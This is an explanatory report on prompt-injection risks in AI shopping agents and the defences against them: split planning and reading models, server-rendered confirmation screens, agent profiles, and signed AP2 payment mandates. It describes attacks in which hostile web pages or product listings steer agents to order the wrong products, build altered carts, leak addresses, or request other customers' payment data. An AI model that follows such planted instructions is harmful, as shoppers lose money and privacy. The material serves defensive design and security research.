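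Peters-Gill and colleagues address systems in which one agent gives work to another. A shop might have one agent that reads product pages and another that places orders, each protected by CaMeL. If the ordering agent receives a summary of a hostile page as part of its instructions, it treats the summary as the user's own words. In the researchers' demonstration, an agent asked to send a colleague a summary of job applicants also emailed it to an attacker.

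Multi-CaMeL, an extension of CaMeL, passes instructions and outside data between agents separately. In its developers' tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% rate is low, but any successful attack means that CaMeL's guarantee no longer holds once agents pass text to each other.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that a retailer can apply to an existing design. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

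- It reads untrusted text.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or send information out.

A shopping assistant that reads reviews, has access to the shopper's order history and places orders combines untrusted content, private data and the ability to act. If an assistant needs all three, a person should approve its actions, or the system needs another reliable check. Meta's closest example is a travel assistant that searches the web and has access to the user's private details. It asks the user to confirm each booking or payment, and it can't open web addresses that it has composed itself.

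An agent's permissions can also change during a session. A shopping assistant could research products on the web without access to the account, then lose web access before it opens the order history. The shopper would have to start a new session to search the web again. The switch does not erase hostile text the model has already read, so a purchase would still need the shopper's approval.

Meta doesn't report how many tasks an assistant can no longer complete under the rule, and says the rule doesn't protect against ordinary mistakes or misleading answers. It is also unclear how the rule applies to a shopping cart. An assistant without private data could still add an overpriced toaster to the cart, an annoyance less serious than the harms the rule addresses.

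### What a confirmation screen has to show

Asking shoppers to confirm an action works only if they can tell from the screen what is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless on their own. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Misled by a supplier's note, the agent copies the full invoices into a file and then asks permission to send it. An ordinary approval screen doesn't reveal the problem, because the recipient is correct and the file name looks normal.

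A hostile page could lead the assistant to pick a scented detergent for a shopper who asked for a fragrance-free one. The shopper would see nothing wrong with "Detergent, 2 litres, $14", but might catch the mistake if the screen showed the original request next to the word "scented".

Hossain and colleagues recommend four things: repeat the user's original limits word for word, show the exact action, state its overall effect in one sentence, and let the user check the evidence. For a shopping order, the screen should show:

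- the product, the seller and the quantity
- the total price, and how much it differs from the last order
- the delivery address
- the shopper's own request
- whether the shopper can cancel, and until when

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests telling users whether they can undo an action and asking more firmly for confirmation when they can't.

The model must not write this screen, because whatever misled it about the order could also make it describe the order falsely. F-Secure's agent almost never mentioned the details it had leaked. Hossain and colleagues note in *Are You Sure?* that people rarely notice such deception, citing a 303-person experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026). In that experiment, effective warnings interrupted the user and were easy to verify.

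The server should fill in the confirmation screen from its own record of the pending order. When the shopper taps "buy", the app sends the approval to the server without involving the model. If the price, quantity or address changes afterwards, the server discards the approval and asks again. A "yes" typed in the chat is less reliable, because the model has to interpret it and might apply it to a different order.

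### How often people approve without reading

Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 volunteers. Each person saw one kind of screen and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
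| The user's limits and a full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the overall effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. They also took about twice as long as with the short description and rejected more of the safe actions. With only 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The gap between the short description and the best screen is much larger, so a retailer would gain most from simply showing the missing facts.

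The volunteers knew their task was to review actions, but people with other work to do may pay much less attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding assistant that asked permission before running commands. At one point, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

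An automated check caught 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with that check. Coding sessions also produce far more requests than shopping does. Still, in ordinary use, Anthropic's customers approved 97% of single requests but rejected 39% of whole plans. Shoppers might likewise read one summary of a weekly order more carefully than 20 separate questions about its items.

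Some people approve extra spending even when the screen is clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands. The assistant tried to add $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass that the assigned tasks did not include. Of the 34 people who had to approve every action, about a third approved the insurance and about a third approved the lounge pass. Some may have wanted the insurance, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

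Standing rules did not help. Another 35 people decided in advance whether the assistant could always spend money, had to ask first, or could never spend it, and set similar rules for three other kinds of action. For spending, 31 chose "ask", and 19 of those 31 then approved the insurance. The 35 people blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% among people who decided on each action individually. Yan recruited some of the 35 later, so the comparison is not fully random, but it gives retailers no reason to expect that a settings page can replace a good confirmation screen.

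Too many approval requests can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of problems with agents that handle files. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically. Another cause of the problems was requests that showed a technical command but not its effect on the files.

### When cancelling later is enough

A free cancellation period, such as Amazon's 24 hours, lets the assistant place orders without asking the shopper about each one, but it only helps if the shopper notices a bad order. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a bad order does if the shopper doesn't cancel it.

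Suppose a shop handles 1,000 scheduled detergent orders, and hostile text has altered ten of them. If the shop asks shoppers to confirm each order and 10% don't answer, 99 households with a correct order don't get their detergent. If the shoppers who do answer approve a quarter of the altered orders, about two wrong orders go through. If the shop instead places every order and half of the affected shoppers cancel in time, five wrong orders go through, but so do all 990 correct ones.

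Asking the shopper first prevents about three wrong orders and causes 99 missed deliveries. That would be worthwhile for a $900 television but not for a $14 bottle of detergent. The shop could treat silence as approval only when an order has the same product and address as an earlier one and a similar price. Most attacks would need to change at least one of these, which would prompt the server to ask the shopper.

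### Redesigning an assistant that researches and reorders

Suppose an assistant uses web pages to compare products and also reorders household goods. In the original version, one model does everything. The redesigned version splits the work between a planning model, which never reads outside text, and a reading model, which has no tools.

| Task | Original tool | Redesigned tool |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the catalogue | Returns full listings to the model | Gives the planning model product numbers and checked facts such as price and size |
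| Reading web pages | Fetches any address the model writes | Fetches a numbered result from an approved site for the reading model |
| Checking past orders | Accepts any customer number and returns full orders | Uses the login and returns product numbers, quantities and dates |
| Ordering | Accepts any product, quantity and address | Proposes one item the shopper has bought before, for the default address |
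| Changing orders and addresses | Edits any field | No tool, only a link to the order page |
| Comparing prices | Runs code written by the model | Uses a price-per-wash calculator |

The planning model works with product numbers instead of names because a seller could put an instruction in a product name. The app adds the names later. The server also limits each reorder to $60 and twice the shopper's usual quantity.

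A shopper asks, "Is anything better than my usual detergent? If not, reorder it." One of the web pages contains hostile text. It falsely says that the shopper's brand damages washing machines, and it tells assistants to order six bottles of a $24 rival and open a web address that includes the shopper's home address.

The original assistant reads the page with the same model that controls its tools. Misled by the text, the model looks up the shopper's home address and sends it to the attacker's server in a web request. It then orders the six bottles for $144 and tells the shopper that the usual brand was unsafe. The shopper may cancel the order but has no sign that the address has leaked.

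In the redesigned version, the planning model first writes a plan to collect scores for both detergents, show the comparison and, if the rival is no better, propose a reorder of the usual one. If the hostile page is not on an approved site, the server never fetches it. But the attacker could get the text onto an approved site, perhaps by posting it as a reader's comment under a genuine review.

The reading model can only return a score from one to five for each detergent. The hostile text makes it give the usual brand a one and the rival a five. From four honest pages, it gives the usual brand four fours and the rival three threes and a four. If the software averaged these scores, the rival would win by 3.6 to 3.4 because of the one hostile page. The software therefore uses the median, the middle score, which is four for the usual brand and three for the rival.

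The server then shows a confirmation screen with the usual detergent, the normal quantity, the price and the address. The planning model never received the hostile text, and it has no tool that could send the home address to an outside site or order the rival product. If three of the five pages had been hostile, the rival could have won the comparison, and the assistant would not have proposed the reorder. The shopper would have received bad advice but would still have had to buy the rival product themselves.

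The redesigned assistant passes Meta's test because no single model has all three properties. The planning model can access the order history and propose orders but receives no untrusted text. The reading model processes untrusted text but has no tools or account access.

The shopper gives up several things in return:

- The assistant can't use a small forum or any other site that isn't on the list.
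- It can report that a detergent scored three, but not that a reviewer found it left marks on dark clothes.
- It can't buy a new brand, even when the shopper asks for it by name.
- It can't order ten bottles for a school fair, send one to a relative or correct a postcode.
- It can't do a calculation that its developers didn't foresee.

The retailer can restore some of these functions at little risk. It could link to the web pages so the shopper can read about the marks on dark clothes. It could also let the shopper add a new brand to the cart from the comparison screen, since the shopper would choose the product and pay at the normal checkout. Letting the assistant read any site, or giving the planning model the full text of a page, would remove much more of the protection.

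## Using the assistant outside the retailer's app

Confirmation screens and spending limits are easiest to enforce when the retailer runs the app, the assistant and the servers. Retailers now also let customers shop through systems that other companies partly run. A customer can use Walmart's Sparky inside ChatGPT, text Amazon's assistant, or use an external shopping agent (another company's AI agent that shops at the retailer for the customer). The customer and the retailer then also have to trust the chat company, the phone company or the agent's developer.

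| Route | Who authenticates the shopper | Who holds the payment details | Whose model reads outside text | Who can stop an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's assistant in a chat service, such as Sparky in ChatGPT | Walmart, through its login | Walmart | The chat company's and Walmart's | The shopper at Walmart's checkout, or Walmart |
| Retailer's assistant by text message, as Amazon is testing | Amazon, through a linked phone number | Amazon | Amazon's | Amazon; it is unclear how the shopper can do so by text |
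| External agent with its own profile, as Walmart plans | Walmart, when the shopper links the agent | Walmart | The agent developer's | Walmart, or the shopper if each purchase needs approval |
| External agent that uses the shopper's own login | The retailer, which may mistake the agent for the shopper | The retailer, but the agent may hold the password | The agent developer's | The retailer, or the shopper if the agent asks first |

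### Sparky inside ChatGPT and Gemini

In October 2025, Walmart (2025) announced that customers would soon be able to buy its products in ChatGPT through OpenAI's Instant Checkout. A trial began in November with about 200,000 products. In this kind of checkout, according to documentation from the payment company Stripe, the chat service sends the retailer a payment token in place of the card details. The retailer uses the token to take the payment and returns the order details.

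*Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that conversion in the trial was about a third of the rate when users clicked through to Walmart's website. Part of that gap may again reflect who chose to click through. Walmart ended the trial in March 2026, and a senior official called the experience unsatisfying. OpenAI was also phasing out Instant Checkout in favour of checkouts that retailers control.

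Walmart then put Sparky itself into ChatGPT, at first for paying subscribers, and planned to add it to Gemini the following month. Shoppers log in to their Walmart account, their cart stays the same in both places, and they pay in Walmart's own system. Walmart made the change because of sales, but it also benefits security because the chat company no longer handles the payment and Walmart can show its own confirmation screen. The drawback is that shoppers have to log in and go through one more step.

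Two companies' models now take part in the conversation. A Walmart executive quoted in Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision* describes Gemini as a partner to Walmart's own agent, Sparky. Suppose a shopper asks Gemini about pushchairs, and Gemini reads a hostile web page that falsely claims one brand is unsafe. Gemini might then ask Sparky for a rival brand. Sparky would receive an ordinary request from a logged-in customer, with no sign that the web page had influenced it.

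Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated that one agent can treat another agent's summary as the user's own words. Walmart can limit the damage by having Sparky treat messages from Gemini as outside text and by accepting approval only at its own checkout. A shopper who has already approved an order through Gemini would then have to approve it again.

If Sparky's answer mentions past purchases or a delivery address, the chat company may also receive those details, depending on how the two systems connect. Sparky can avoid this by giving only general answers in the chat and linking to Walmart's site for the rest.

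### Ordering by text message

On 6 November 2026, Amazon began letting a small group of invited US customers text its assistant. They can compare products, track prices and have the assistant complete purchases (Coglianese, 2026, *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa*). One message can cover several errands, such as buying dog food, a birthday present and kitchen roll, according to a German report on the launch, *Amazon* (Schock, 2026). Amazon planned to invite millions more customers within weeks.

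To order by text, customers first accept Amazon's terms and link a phone number, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Adds Text Ordering to Alexa for Shopping in U.S. Rollout* (2026). Amazon's model still processes the request and Amazon still stores the customer's card, but the phone number now helps to identify the customer. A phone number is weaker proof of identity than a login because senders can sometimes forge the number on a text message, and criminals have persuaded phone companies to move a victim's number to another phone. App attestation can't verify these messages because they don't come from Amazon's app.

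If retailers sent text orders only to the customer's default address, as Amazon does with automatic purchases, they would limit theft, but customers couldn't send a gift straight to a friend.

Text messages also make confirmation harder, because the assistant has no screen and a typed "yes" is unreliable. Ordinary software could instead send a fixed message with the product, price, destination and a short code for that order, and place the order only if the customer replied with the code. For expensive items, the message could link to a confirmation screen in the app, although customers who text to avoid opening the app would lose some convenience.

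Strangers can also pretend to be the assistant. The real contact appears on the phone as "Alexa Shopping", but anyone can use that name in a message. Customers who get used to buying by text may be more likely to trust a fake message that reports a delivery problem or asks for card details.

### Walmart's separate entrance for agents

A retailer has no control over an external agent's model or the web pages the agent reads. Walmart responded on 21 October 2026 with the Walmart Agent Gateway, a direct connection for agents, along with Agent Profiles and a set of terms that agents must follow.

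Many agents currently shop on Walmart's website by logging in as the customer. *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the order history then doesn't show whether the customer or the agent made a purchase, and that agents get stuck on pages designed for people.

The gateway lets an agent search for products and complete purchases without using those pages. It began as an invitation-only test for agent developers. The first time an agent shops through it, Walmart creates a profile for that agent in the customer's account. The customer links the agent to the account by signing in to Walmart. Walmart planned to launch the profiles by late November.

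Customers can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy within a spending limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. They can see the agent's purchases separately and withdraw its access at any time. KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports that agents can't access card data and that Walmart may block any agent that breaks its rules.

Walmart compares a profile to an extra cardholder on a credit card, but it hasn't said whether the spending limit applies to each order, day or month. If the limit were $100 per order, a misled agent could spend $1,000 in ten orders. A $100 monthly limit would cap the loss at $100 a month, but it would be too low for most families' weekly shopping.

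Profiles also can't make an agent's advice reliable. An agent that has read a hostile page may choose the wrong $40 toaster without exceeding its spending limit. If an agent's developer has stored or leaked an address, Walmart can cite its terms as a reason to cut the agent off, but that won't recover the address.

### Why Amazon blocked Muse

Meta released Muse, a general AI agent that can also shop, in September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse and blocked the agent after Meta refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026).

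Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as its reasons for blocking Meta's Muse assistant, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). It said Muse appeared to access its store without authorisation and to save customers' credentials. If Muse does save passwords, that is a serious weakness, because a saved password could let the agent, or anyone who stole the password, do almost anything the customer can do, including change the default address.

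Amazon also has a commercial interest in blocking outside agents. It sells advertising in its store, and an agent that compares products for a customer may ignore the adverts. Chief executive Andy Jassy said outside agents had not caused Amazon's recent weak advertising growth. He expects Amazon to work with general agents eventually but wants its own assistant to be the main one customers use on Amazon. According to Constantin, Jassy argues that outside agents are no more convenient than going to a retailer directly, and that Amazon's assistant already has each customer's purchase history, address and payment details.

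Meta says shopping is already the most common use of Muse. Its users have good reason to want Amazon included, because an agent that compares prices across shops is less useful without one of the largest. A retailer also has less reason to let its own assistant send them to a cheaper competitor. Amazon offers a similar service, Buy for Me, which places orders at other companies' shops.

Courts have not settled whether a shop can keep such agents out. In March 2026, Amazon won a court order blocking Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. An appeals court overturned the order in August, and Coglianese reported in November that the case was continuing.

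Walmart's profiles address the password problem without blocking all agents. But the agent's developer must build a connection to Walmart, and customers can't use an agent that Walmart hasn't admitted. Blocking Muse gives Amazon more control, but customers lose the option of using it, and some may look for less visible ways to let an agent log in.

### What the Universal Commerce Protocol exposes

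Google introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026 as a shared way for agents to use retailers' systems. Without a shared protocol, an agent that shops at 50 retailers would need 50 different connections. A slide by Handa (2026) about UCP's development includes Amazon and Meta alongside Google, Shopify and Target, so Amazon's dispute with Muse doesn't mean it opposes every connection to outside agents.

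A retailer publishes a profile at a standard web address, listing the functions it offers. According to UCP's *Core Concepts*, these can include:

- searching the catalogue and looking up a product
- filling a cart and checking out
- following an order
- linking a customer's account
- finding a store
- answering questions about the retailer's policies

The agent has a profile too, and the two sides can use only the functions listed in both profiles. The January release covered checkout, payment and orders. The April release added the catalogue, the cart and account linking.

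UCP lets an agent with a public profile contact a retailer without registering first. This makes it easier for small developers to build agents, but lets more unknown agents reach the retailer's systems. An agent can sign its messages to prove which profile they came from, but the signature can't prove that the agent's developer is honest or that nobody has misled the agent's model. A retailer could open catalogue search to everyone and restrict account linking and checkout to agents it has vetted. Unvetted agents could then recommend products but would have to send shoppers to the retailer's site to buy them.

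Retailers keep control of their prices and normally remain responsible for the sale. A separate company, such as a digital wallet provider, can store the card details and issue a payment token, so the agent never needs the card number.

### How a signed payment instruction works

Online card payments are usually designed for a person to click "buy". When an agent places the order, the retailer and the bank need evidence that the customer agreed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is meant to provide this evidence, and UCP can use AP2 at checkout.

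AP2 relies on mandates, which are permissions with a digital signature. The signer uses a secret key, and others can check the signature without knowing the secret. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines one mandate that permits the purchase and another that permits the payment. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, set out the process in detail. If a shopper asks an agent for running shoes and is there to approve the order, it works as follows:

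1. The agent finds a $60 pair and fills a cart at the retailer.
2. The retailer signs the checkout, which lists the items and the total.
3. The agent asks the shopper's wallet provider which payment methods are available and selects one.
4. The agent prepares the purchase mandate and the payment mandate. Both contain a fingerprint of the signed checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the order.
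5. A trusted screen shows the order to the shopper. Ordinary software must run this screen, not a language model.
6. The shopper approves, and a signature goes on both mandates.
7. The wallet provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token for this purchase.
8. The agent sends the purchase mandate and the token to the retailer, which checks that the order matches the one it signed and has its payment processor take the money.
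9. The retailer and the payment processor return signed receipts.

If someone changes the price to $70 after the shopper approves, the fingerprint no longer matches and the retailer rejects the order. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what each side agreed to.

Either the shopper's wallet or the company behind the agent can sign the shopper's approval. The wallet signs with a key tied to a payment credential, such as one issued by a bank. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* explains that if the company signs instead, the retailer trusts it to have obtained the shopper's consent. The second method requires less from the wallet but makes the agent's company a more important point of failure.

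Since April 2026, AP2 has also covered purchases made while the shopper is away. The shopper approves limits beforehand, such as a maximum price or a list of permitted shops, and the agent later signs the finished order with its own key. The retailer and the wallet provider check that the order stays within those limits. The permission should expire as soon as practical, so that a misled agent has less time to use it.

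Once a retailer and an agent agree to use AP2 for a UCP checkout, neither can switch back to an unprotected one, so an attacker can't avoid the checks by leaving out the mandate. Retailers that don't offer AP2 can still use UCP.

### Attacks that leave the signatures valid

The signatures prove that nobody changed the order after approval, but a misled agent may have chosen the wrong product before then. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested this with a simulated shop run by four Gemini 2.5 Flash agents. Every trial used invented customer data and the same request for outdoor basketball shoes.

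In ten ordinary trials, the agent ranked suitable products first. When the researchers added hostile instructions to one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six the product clearly conflicted with the shopper's request. In ten more trials, a malicious user tried to get another customer's data and succeeded twice. In three of the others, the agent partly attempted to get the data.

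With only ten trials, two leaks are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The shopper would still have to approve the shoes. The leaks happened because the agent accepted a false identity from the user. Taking the identity from the login can prevent this, but a signature on the eventual payment can't.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) got similar results in a larger study with merchants as the attackers, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They planted text in product listings and tested the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default. They also built a defence.

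| What the planted text made the agent do | Attack success | What the proposed defence does |
|---|---|---|
| Request another customer's payment methods | 90% | Blocks the request, because the agent can no longer name a customer |
| Build a cart that differed from what the shopper saw | 56% | Blocks the order after comparing the cart with the listing |
| Choose a more expensive product because of a factual claim | 73.3% | Asks the shopper about spending they did not authorise |

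In tests, the defence blocked the false carts and the requests for other customers' data without blocking any legitimate ones. Misleading factual claims are harder to block because the product, price and cart all match the listing. This attack worked to some extent on all 17 Google models tested, but only 1.2% of the time on one model from another company. A retailer can't choose which model an external agent uses, so it can't rely on the model to resist the attack.

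AP2's designers accept that they can't prevent prompt injection and use limits to contain the damage. Louck and colleagues found that the sample agent for purchases made with the shopper present set no limits. A developer who copies it gets the signatures but not this protection. The agent also looks up payment methods before any mandate exists, so limits couldn't protect that step.

Suppose a hostile listing makes the agent treat the $60 shoes as out of stock and choose a $95 pair instead. If the shopper set a $100 maximum, the order passes every check. A $65 maximum would block the order, but it would also block a legitimate one if the price of the right shoes rose to $66. Asking the shopper about any large price increase would prevent some of these failures, but the shopper could no longer leave the whole task to the agent.

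None of these attacks took place in a real shop. In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues found no complete public system using AP2, so they built their own. They listed 48 possible threats and rated eight as high risk in at least one setup. Their list can help developers decide what to test, but it doesn't show how often criminals will succeed.

### Two hypothetical frauds

Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes two hypothetical scenarios in which criminals misuse shopping agents. The team used language models to help write the scenarios. Palo Alto Networks sells AI security products.

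In the gift card scenario, a shopper's agent looks for coupons on a hostile website, and the site makes it add a $100 gift card for the attacker to the shopper's cart. The shopper approves the purchase because the screen shows only the total. AP2 would record this as a valid approval. An itemised confirmation screen would reveal the gift card.

In the refund scenario, a product listing contains hidden instructions for an agent to claim a refund without sending the item back. Unit 42 imagines criminals making 10,000 false returns in an hour. The attack would work only if the retailer's server let the agent skip the usual checks, and UCP's published example functions don't include one for issuing refunds. A retailer that adds such a function can have its server hold the refund until the delivery company scans the returned parcel. Honest customers would then wait longer for their money, so the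 retailer might still refund small amounts immediately to customers with a good record.
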